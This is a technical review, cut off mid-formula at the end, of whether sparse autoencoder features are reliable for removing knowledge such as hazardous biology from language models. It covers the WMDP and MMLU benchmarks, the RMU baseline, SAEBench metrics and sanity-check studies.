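# Reliability of sparse autoencoder features for machine unlearning

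## How unlearning with sparse autoencoders works

Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, trace much of the interest to privacy law. European data protection rules let people demand the deletion of their personal data, but a trained model doesn't store that data as separate records that can be deleted. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, add further reasons for unlearning. Publishers object to the use of copyrighted text, and some knowledge, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, is dangerous if misused.

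Some unlearning methods use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that expresses a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction represents one subject. To remove virology from a model, someone can then find the virology directions and suppress them. The result depends largely on the directions, which the SAE learns without being trained to isolate virology.

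### What unlearning aims at

The ideal result is easy to state. Take the training data, throw out the part to forget, and train a new model on the rest. Ren and colleagues write $p^*$ for the distribution of outputs that such a model would give, and define unlearning as the search for the closest distribution within a method's reach:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $D$ is a measure of distance between distributions, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of output distributions the method can produce. Retraining a large model on request is far too expensive, which is why unlearning is used. So in practice $p^*$ is unknown, and every method only approximates it.

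Practical methods use two collections of example text, a forget set showing what to remove and a retain set showing what to keep. In the textbook definition, the retain set is the rest of the training data. The terms are looser for dangerous knowledge, because the aim is to remove a whole subject and nobody has a list of every document that taught it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of biology papers as its forget set for biosecurity and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as its retain set. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) used abstracts on general biology as the retain set instead. The choice matters because Wikipedia articles are a fair sample of general English but give a method hardly any guidance on which biology to keep.

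Forgetting one subject conflicts with retaining another when the two share knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues give the example of a question about making a virus more transmissible and a harmless one about how the immune system responds to infection, which draw on much of the same knowledge. Every method has some setting for how strongly it removes the unwanted knowledge, and a stronger setting usually removes more of what should stay. A forgetting score is therefore of little use on its own, since a model that answered every question with gibberish would score perfectly. Ashuach and colleagues tested 200 combinations of settings for each method they compared, and plotted accuracy on the unwanted subject against accuracy on the neighbouring harmless one.

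### From neurons to features

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the model's activation at that point and written $h$ below. Looking for a virology neuron, a single number that rises when the text concerns viruses, mostly fails because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Silencing that neuron to remove the Korean would also interfere with the citations.

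A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains the reasoning. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network that needs more must use overlapping directions, and the interference is tolerable if few are in use at once. If that is right, the natural units are directions rather than neurons, and it should be possible to recover them by searching for a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed to rebuild any given activation. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such features.

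Some evidence suggests that SAE features are cleaner than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from texts on which the feature fired, then predict from the description alone where else the feature would fire. SAE features did better than neurons, random directions or directions from standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal by the last.

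An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the model's activation into feature activations, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of the original:

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(h) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the feature activations to zero. Each column $v_i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction of feature $i$, and the columns together make up the dictionary. Written out in full, the model's activation is then

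$$h = \sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(h)$$

where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ fires and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce.

To train an SAE, researchers collect activations while the model reads large amounts of general text, and adjust the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(h))$$

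The first term is the size of the error. The second grows with the number or strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Neither term measures what the features mean. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that a low loss shows good reconstruction from few features, but doesn't show that the SAE has recovered any particular structure. An SAE could have a very low loss without containing anything that a biologist would recognise as virology.

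Three designs are in common use, and they differ mainly in $\sigma$:

- ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves the others alone. The sparsity comes from a penalty on the sum of the feature activations (L1), which has the side effect of making them all too small.
- TopK, the choice in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
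- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature its own threshold, zeroes scores below it and passes higher ones unchanged. Its penalty counts the active features directly. The average of that count per token is L0, the usual measure of sparsity.

### Encode, select, change, decode

The basic unlearning procedure encodes the model's activation into features, selects the features tied to the unwanted subject, changes their values, and decodes the result into an activation that the model uses to continue its computation. Suppose, for example, that an activation has only two numbers, the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, and the dictionary has three features: growing viruses in the laboratory, with direction (1, 0); cell biology in general, with direction (0.6, 0.8); and cooking, with direction (0, 1).

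The model's activation at a token in a passage on culturing a virus is (4.3, 1.5). The encoder's scores for the three features are 3, 2 and 0.4 before $\sigma$ is applied. Here $\sigma$ is a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5, so it sets the cooking score of 0.4 to zero, and the feature activations are (3, 2, 0). The decoder reconstructs the activation as 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6), so the reconstruction error is (0.1, −0.1).

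Researchers select the features beforehand by running two collections of text, the forget set and the retain set, through the model and the SAE. The virus feature fires often on the forget set and rarely on the retain set, so it goes on the list.

The change is usually a clamp: wherever the feature fires, its activation becomes a fixed negative number. Setting it to zero might seem more natural, but zero proved too weak in early experiments. With a clamp at −5, the feature activations go from (3, 2, 0) to (−5, 2, 0). To decode, the safest course is to add only the difference to the original activation:

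$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}\,(f' - f)$$

Here that is (4.3, 1.5) + (−8) × (1, 0) = (−3.7, 1.5). The alternative is to give the model the decoder's output, (−3.8, 1.6), but this removes the reconstruction error as well as the virology. The difference is trivial in this toy example but can be large in a real model. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) replaced a small model's activations with their unedited reconstructions, and its prediction loss on ordinary web text rose by 0.89. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the error term, so that nobody mistakes damage from poor reconstruction for an effect of the edit.

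The edit in the toy case also has a side effect. It changes the activation along the cell-biology direction from 3.78 to −1.02, even though it did not alter the cell-biology feature itself. That feature's direction overlaps with the virus feature's, so a large push along one is also a sizeable push along the other. Having three features in two dimensions makes the overlap much worse than usual, but real dictionaries are crowded too. One SAE that Farrell and colleagues trained has about 16,000 features, of which about 20 are active on an average token.

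Methods differ in how they carry out the change. Farrell and colleagues clamp features while the model runs. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) do the same in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, but only on inputs that a classifier flags. CRISP replaces the last two steps with further training, so that the model itself stops activating the selected features.

### WMDP, MMLU and RMU

Most of these studies use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test from Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, of which 1,273 are on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The test is a proxy because a public test of actual weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Its questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or is a component of the dangerous kind. At least two experts from different organisations checked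 each question. Guessing gives a score of 25%, so that is the target after unlearning. A far lower score would be suspicious, because a model has to recognise the right answer to avoid it so reliably.

The usual test for side effects is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. How well it detects side effects depends on which subjects a study uses. Farrell and colleagues used US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, which are all more or less remote from weapons biology, so a method could ruin a model's knowledge of ordinary cell biology and still get a perfect score. Ashuach and colleagues also used school and college biology questions, which make the test harder and more relevant.

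RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues published alongside the benchmark, and later work generally compares itself with it. It involves no SAE. It is a form of fine-tuning, that is, further training that alters the model's weights, and it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\|_2^2$$

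where $M(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer on token $t$, before or after the fine-tuning. On forget text, the first term drives the activation towards $c\,u$, a fixed random direction $u$ scaled up by $c$, which later layers have trouble processing. On retain text, the second term holds the activation where it was, and $\alpha$ sets the trade-off.

On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, RMU cut biosecurity accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.0% to 28.2%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, accuracy dropped steeply on the MMLU subjects closest to the targets, virology and computer security, and Li and colleagues attributed this partly to the WikiText retain set. RMU is an awkward comparison for SAE methods because its direction $u$ is random, and a method that finds meaningful directions should gain something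 from them.

The benchmarks and the baseline in this area have changed little. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still tests on WMDP and MMLU, uses WikiText as the retain set and compares its method with RMU.

### Questions the model gets right in every order

Random guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, and a model's score doesn't show which correct answers were guesses. To filter out lucky guesses, Farrell and colleagues put each question to the unedited model 24 times, once for each order of the options, and kept only the questions it answered correctly every time. A model that always picks option A is right in only 6 of the 24 orders, so the question is removed. Gemma-2b-it, a small open chat model from Google, answered 560 of the 1,273 biosecurity questions (44.0%) correctly under ordinary testing, but only 172 (13.5%) in all 24 orders.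 Muhamed and colleagues applied the same filter to the newer gemma-2-2b-it and kept 522 biosecurity and 275 cybersecurity questions. Both teams also filtered their MMLU questions this way.

The unedited model scores 100% on such a subset because the subset contains only questions it answered correctly. Comparing these scores with scores on unfiltered questions can therefore mislead. Muhamed and colleagues report a biosecurity score of 50.00% for RMU on filtered questions. Ashuach and colleagues, using the closely related Gemma-2-2B, report 27.79% on unfiltered questions, down from 55.26%. If the two scores are compared directly, RMU seems to have half failed in the first study and to have brought the model close to chance in the second.

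Converting roughly between the filtered and raw scales explains much of the gap. If the model reliably knows 522 of the 1,273 questions, or 41%, and guesses the rest, its raw accuracy should be about 56%, which is close to what Ashuach and colleagues measured. If it then gets half of those 522 questions wrong, it scores 50% on the filtered scale and about 35% on the raw one. The remaining difference could easily come from the settings, since Muhamed and colleagues only considered versions of each method that kept at least 99% of the MMLU score. Filtered scores for two different models are also not strictly comparable, because each model gets its own list of questions.

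The filter also discards questions that the model partly knows. If gemma-2b-it had known the answers to its 172 questions and guessed randomly on the other 1,101, it would have answered about 447 correctly, but it answered 560. The extra hundred or so correct answers reflect partial knowledge, and a test restricted to the 172 questions cannot show whether unlearning removed it.

Reordering the options does not remove every clue either. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biosecurity questions, and that "All of the above" is usually correct where it appears. When they deleted the questions and showed gemma-2b-it only the options, it still chose correctly in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172. In the worst case, the model got all 39 through exam technique alone, though spotting some of the answers may take some knowledge of biology. A model that had lost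 all the relevant biology but kept its technique would then get those 39 right and a quarter of the others, for a score of 42%. A filtered score well above 25% may therefore overstate how much knowledge is left.

### What the procedure needs from the features

The features must meet five conditions for this method to remove a subject. First, they must cover the subject. No feature represents the knowledge left in the reconstruction error, so nobody can select it, and an edit that preserves the error also preserves that knowledge.

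The features must also not be entangled, meaning that they must not serve both the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep. For example, if a feature fires on both dangerous and harmless biology, clamping it affects both. Overlapping feature directions, as in the toy example, can do similar damage even when each feature fires on exactly the right texts.

Someone then has to identify the right features, usually from firing statistics or a short written label. Both can mislead. If the forget set consists of scientific papers and the retain set of encyclopedia articles, a feature that responds to the layout of scientific papers would wrongly look like an excellent candidate. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis. They consider a label based only on selected examples weakly supported until it predicts the feature's behaviour on new texts, including near misses.

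Even a correctly identified feature is of little use if it does not fire whenever the subject comes up, because a clamp that acts only where the feature is active leaves every other token unchanged. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires only on apostrophes but misses some of them, such as those in "I'll" and "don't", which other features handle. Suppressing the apostrophe feature would leave those in place. In a related failure called absorption, a general feature does not fire on some of its cases because a more specific feature fires instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a feature's inactivity does not prove that the information is absent.

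Lastly, editing the feature has to change the model's output. A model can have more than one route to the same answer, so blocking one may have no visible effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an edit did change the answer, but through a route that had been dormant until the edit activated it. Such an edit can be useful for controlling a model, but it is poor evidence that the model stored the knowledge in that feature.

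Ashuach and colleagues list CRISP's reliance on pre-trained SAEs as its first limitation, and say the method may work less well where these SAEs "fail to capture disentangled or interpretable features". They tested CRISP with two published collections of SAEs, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, so their good results depend on those collections being good enough.

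## Quality scores for a pre-trained autoencoder

Anyone who uses a published SAE, as Ashuach and colleagues did, has to choose it mainly by its quality scores, before knowing whether its features suit the task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight kinds of score in *SAEBench*, now the standard test suite, and ran it on more than 200 SAEs. Only one kind of score measures unlearning. The other seven measure properties that unlearning seems to need, such as accurate reconstruction or features with a clear meaning.

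### Reconstruction and sparsity

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the natural variation in the model's activations:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathbb{E}[h]\|_2^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the average activation.

SAEBench measures reconstruction through the model's predictions instead, with a score called loss recovered:

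$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace it. Zeroing a layer severely damages the model, so the gap between $H_0$ and $H_{\text{orig}}$ is very large. A score of 95% leaves 5% of that gap unrecovered, which can still be a noticeable loss of ability.

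Neither number means much without L0, because an SAE can reconstruct well simply by using many features at once. Even an SAE that reconstructs well with a low L0 may explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE, which could have a separate feature for every possible activation and so reconstruct everything with one active feature at a time.

### Knowledge in the reconstruction error

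Reconstruction error limits what an unlearning edit can remove. If the edit keeps the error term $\varepsilon(h)$, any information about viruses in that term passes unchanged to the later layers. A strong clamp might still overwhelm this information and keep the model from using it, but would not remove it.

Dropping the error term removes the hidden knowledge, but also much else. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and performance fell on the retain set and on Wikipedia text before they had removed any features.

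High explained variance doesn't show that the error is free of the unwanted subject, because the score is an average in which large components count most. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated components, one per concept, where concept $j$ has average squared size $E_j$ and the SAE captures a fraction $C_j$ of it. Zehavi and colleagues show that the reconstruction loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

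Training therefore gains most from capturing the largest components. To see how small a forget target can be, they used a Qwen model fine-tuned on facts about invented authors. They removed the background directions from the forget text, then compared the three strongest directions that remained with the three strongest in the background text. The background directions had about 329 times as much energy. At that ratio, an SAE could miss the target completely and lose only 0.3% of its explained variance.

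An invented author is a much narrower target than virology, so the ratio for virology is probably less extreme. Zehavi and colleagues also describe their formula as a stylised account of the training incentive. An SAE may pick up a small component anyway.

Making an SAE larger improves its reconstruction only up to a point. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the curve that best fits reconstruction error against SAE size levels off above zero. It also reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts a large part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a related result on clinical text, where the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs left linear structure in their error that SAEs trained on clinical text captured.

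Published reconstruction scores usually come from general text. SAEBench, for instance, uses OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Someone planning to remove virology would learn more from the explained variance on the forget set.

### Scores for what the features mean

Automated interpretability rates a feature by how well a written description predicts where it fires, much as Cunningham and colleagues did. In SAEBench, GPT-4o mini writes the description and then judges which of 14 new passages activate the feature. Four of the passages do, and the other ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 features. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 71%, provided the random passages did not activate the feature. Because the score is an average over randomly sampled features, it gives little information about the ten or twenty that someone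 plans to clamp.

Sparse probing tests whether a known concept has its own feature. For a concept such as "this biography describes a nurse", the test finds the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a simple classifier on that feature alone. Other versions use two or five features. SAEBench has 35 such tasks, covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics, but none covers hazardous biology. For comparison, a classifier that uses a single raw activation value from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, without an SAE, scores 0.65.

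The causal-editing score comes from a test called RAVEL, which changes one fact and checks that related facts stay the same. The SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a trained mask selects which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. The baseline is therefore about 0.5, because an edit that did nothing would fail on the target fact and preserve all the others.

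Karvonen and colleagues added two scores that set features to zero:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse is female. Zeroing the gender features should make the classifier rely on profession.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the features that matter most for recognising one class, and measures how much more this harms the classifier for that class than the classifiers for other classes.

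Zeroing was a good choice because it removes a concept completely only if the chosen features contain all of it, whereas a strong push on a few features can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others. Clamping features to negative values may likewise stop a model from answering questions about viruses while leaving most of its virology features untouched.

### How SAEBench computes its unlearning score

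The unlearning score follows the method of Farrell and colleagues, with a fixed recipe so that every SAE gets the same treatment:

1. Run 1,024 passages from the WMDP biology corpus and 1,024 from WikiText through the model and the SAE, and record how often each feature fires on each.
2. Discard features that fire on WikiText more often than a threshold, either 0.1% or 1%.
3. Of the rest, take the 10 or 20 that fire most often on the biology corpus.
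4. Clamp them to a negative value wherever they fire, at one of four strengths (25, 50, 100 or 200).
5. Test the model on WMDP biology questions and on four unrelated MMLU subjects, using only questions that it originally answered correctly in every order of the options.

The choices in steps 2 to 4 give 16 combinations. The recipe keeps those with MMLU accuracy above 99% and reports the lowest biology accuracy among them. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes another SAE design, subtracts the result from 1 so that higher means stronger unlearning:

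$$U = 1 - \min_{\theta\,:\,A_{\text{MMLU}}(\theta) > 0.99} A_{\text{WMDP}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is a combination of settings and $A$ is accuracy. On this scale an unedited model scores 0, and a model reduced to guessing scores 0.75.

The score is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 16 attempts, chosen and scored on the same questions. It also measures side effects only on the four MMLU subjects that Farrell and colleagues used, so it does not penalise an SAE whose features are so broad that unlearning with them also removes ordinary biology knowledge.

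In other respects, the recipe may score some SAEs too low. It clamps at most 20 features, even if an SAE divides virology among 200 precise ones, and a better selection rule might find features that firing frequencies miss. The score therefore depends on both the SAE and this particular way of using it. It also covers only biology, because Gemma-2-2B performed well enough to be worth testing on only one of the available unlearning benchmarks.

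### Synthetic activations with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, which makes it hard to check whether an SAE has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and built each activation as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, to match the size and sparsity of the true feature set.

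In the more realistic version of the experiment, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which limits the number of active features per batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered only 7 to 9%. In a simpler version where every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK found 3.

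An SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features because a large dictionary offers so many combinations. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 of them will come fairly close to almost any activation.

Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were common ones, which is a problem for unlearning. Passages about culturing viruses are rare in general web text, so the SAE would probably miss a feature for that subject.

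These artificial features fired independently, unlike real ones, so the test is an imperfect guide. Korznikov and colleagues repeated it on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and again found that SAEs reconstructed the data well but recovered the true features poorly. One BatchTopK SAE explained 89% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest match in the dictionary was only 0.49. TopK again did best, but its advantage disappeared on real activations, so this result doesn't make it a safe choice for language models.

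### SAEs with random parts

With real activations there are no known features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if it is prevented from learning. They trained three handicapped versions alongside each normal SAE, on the same data and with the same settings:

- In the Frozen Decoder version, the decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual, so a feature can fire on sensible text, but its direction is arbitrary.
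- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder version, the directions start out random and can move a little. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8.
- In the Frozen Encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, so chance largely decides which texts activate a feature. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

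The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160. These are the averages that Korznikov and colleagues report over three training runs for BatchTopK:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing (one feature) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
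| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract gives automated interpretability scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the trained SAE. The main text gives 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. About 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues base their main claim, that the baselines match trained SAEs, on the best baseline for each score. The 0.69 for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder and the 0.73 for causal editing from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. No single baseline does well on every score. Across all the models and layers they tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality because there were only three runs per version.

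The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 along another, learned direction. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong alignment. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is practically zero. This rules out a close match with the true feature, but a partial match is still possible.

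The random directions of the Frozen Decoder scored only 0.55 on causal editing, barely above the 0.5 for doing nothing. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the Soft-Frozen limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the score was still 0.68. Some learning is therefore necessary for this test, but a modest amount seems to be enough. This makes causal editing more informative about directions than the headline result suggests, at least at this layer. At layer 19, none of the edits worked. The trained SAE scored just 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51, so comparing them there reveals little about the directions.

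Probing and interpretability scores are more worrying because both can be high even when the feature directions are random or nearly random, and clamping a feature pushes activations along its direction. Among tens of thousands of features, some will track almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues did not compute SAEBench's unlearning score for the baselines, and comparing clamping selected features with pushing along random directions is a separate experiment.

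### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. If interpretability scores reflect what a model has learned, they should fall sharply for a model that has learned nothing. The paper tests this on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

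Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the trained models and on several randomised versions. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated word had a different embedding each time.

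They then sampled 100 features per SAE, had a language model describe each one, and tested whether it could use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. In the largest model, the results for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also similar. The gap in interpretability was wider in small models, so the score partly reflects training, but apparently less as models grow.

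A random network can score well because text has structure. As long as the same word always has the same embedding, traces of it survive a pass through random layers, and an SAE can find a feature that fires on that word and is therefore easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected of more abstract features, while features in randomised models stayed specific to one or a few tokens.

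A feature for the word "virus" would get an excellent interpretability score but be a poor target for unlearning. It would fire on harmless passages about computer viruses and fail to fire on a dangerous experiment described without the word.

Other scores separate trained from random models better. In a similar comparison by Karvonen and colleagues on Pythia-1B, the trained model's SAE scored clearly higher on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability. Part of the probing advantage comes from the model rather than the SAE. Probes on the raw activations reached 94% for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

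### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

A score that measures the right thing can still be too noisy to use. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench scores with three tests.

In one test, each score was computed five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any variation had to come from the scoring. Chanin used this variation to calculate how far apart two single-run results must be before the difference can be trusted. The threshold was 0.004 for causal editing, 0.016 for automated interpretability, 0.035 for standard probing with one feature, and 0.083 for TPP with 50 features, where the average score was only 0.094. The probing gap of 0.03 between trained SAEs and the best baseline in *Sanity Checks* would therefore be too small to trust from single runs, though Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three.

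Another test tracked the scores during SAE training, when a useful score should rise. With 500 features zeroed, both SCR and TPP fell, which would imply that the SAEs were better before training. Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, to imitate the small comparisons that researchers usually make. Chanin could tell the variants apart with any confidence on only 7 of 34 measures: four reconstruction measures, two versions of a probing test called sae-probes, and causal editing.

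The third test used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Across 35 SAEs, standard probing with one feature had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at its usual setting of 10 features. SCR's was 0.65 at 10 features but −0.64 at 500. Even at 10, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

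Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. This is unfortunate for unlearning, since these are the two scores designed to check whether a small set of features contains a whole concept. The most reliable score was sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the standard probing test. But probing scores approach their maximum early. In the synthetic test with 16 features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on concepts that its dictionary was large enough to cover, although the match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing also doesn't show that changing the features would change the model's answers, because a probe only reads them.

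The audit leaves out the unlearning score because it needs a chat model, while the other scores run on base models. There is therefore no equivalent threshold for unlearning, either for rescoring or retraining the same SAE. If two SAEs have unlearning scores of 0.30 and 0.35, Chanin's results don't show whether the difference is meaningful.

### Whether the scores predict unlearning

No published study appears to have tested whether explained variance, interpretability, probing or causal editing predicts how well an SAE works for unlearning. Karvonen and colleagues computed these scores and the unlearning score for the same SAEs, but they don't report how the two are related. They do mention that ReLU SAEs were about as good at unlearning as the other designs, even though they had the worst reconstruction and did worse on five of the eight scores. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary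 Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) relates unlearning to the number of features that fire on both the forget set and the retain set, but reports none of the standard scores.

The nearest evidence is about steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each SAE's interpretability score with how well its features could steer the model towards a concept. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When they kept only the features that steered best, the correlation vanished. Unlearning also depends on a small set of selected features, so an SAE's average interpretability may be just as uninformative there. But unlearning suppresses a concept rather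 than adding one to the output, so the result may not carry over.

For now, the scores are more useful for rejecting an SAE than for approving one. Poor reconstruction rules out any method that feeds the reconstruction to the model. A large error on the forget set is a warning even for methods that keep the error term, because the features may fail to capture much of the subject. If probes trained on small groups of features do badly at telling the forget set from the retain set, there is probably no small group worth clamping. An unlearning score near zero rules out the SAE for SAEBench's unlearning method, though another way of choosing features might do better. Karvonen and colleagues found near-zero scores for Gemma Scope SAEs of every size at the latest layers they tested.

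An SAE can have high explained variance and high interpretability and still fail to capture the subject, so neither score is enough to show that an SAE is suitable. A high probing score shows only that some features track the concepts tested, and a high causal-editing score shows only that edits work on facts about cities and Nobel laureates. SCR and TPP are too unreliable to count for or against an SAE. A high unlearning score is the most direct evidence available, but it covers only one set of biology questions and doesn't test whether the model still knows ordinary biology.

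## Dictionary size, layer, sparsity and training run

Training an SAE for unlearning requires choosing how many features it has, which layer it reads and how many features should fire on each token. The training text and random seed also affect which features it learns. Hatua and colleagues tested dictionary size and layer directly in November 2026. Larger dictionaries made unlearning more selective in their larger models but not in the smallest one, although the study's design makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better features.

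### Unlearning invented authors

The forget set came from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Hatua and colleagues fine-tuned four models on it: GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, with 117 to 774 million parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B. Because the authors don't exist, the models can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. This knowledge is therefore easier to isolate than virology, which a model learns from many documents along with the rest of biology. It is also a less realistic target, since real removal requests seldom have such clear boundaries.

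For every layer of every model, they trained ReLU SAEs with 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K and 64K features (K here means 1,024), which makes 440 combinations of layer and size. Then, for each of 19 authors to forget, they averaged every feature's activation over text about that author and over text about the authors to keep. The difference is the feature's contrast score:

$$c_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{forget}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{retain}}$$

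They took the 50, 100, 200 or 500 features with the highest contrast and multiplied each one's activation by

$$w_i = e^{-4\tilde c_i}$$

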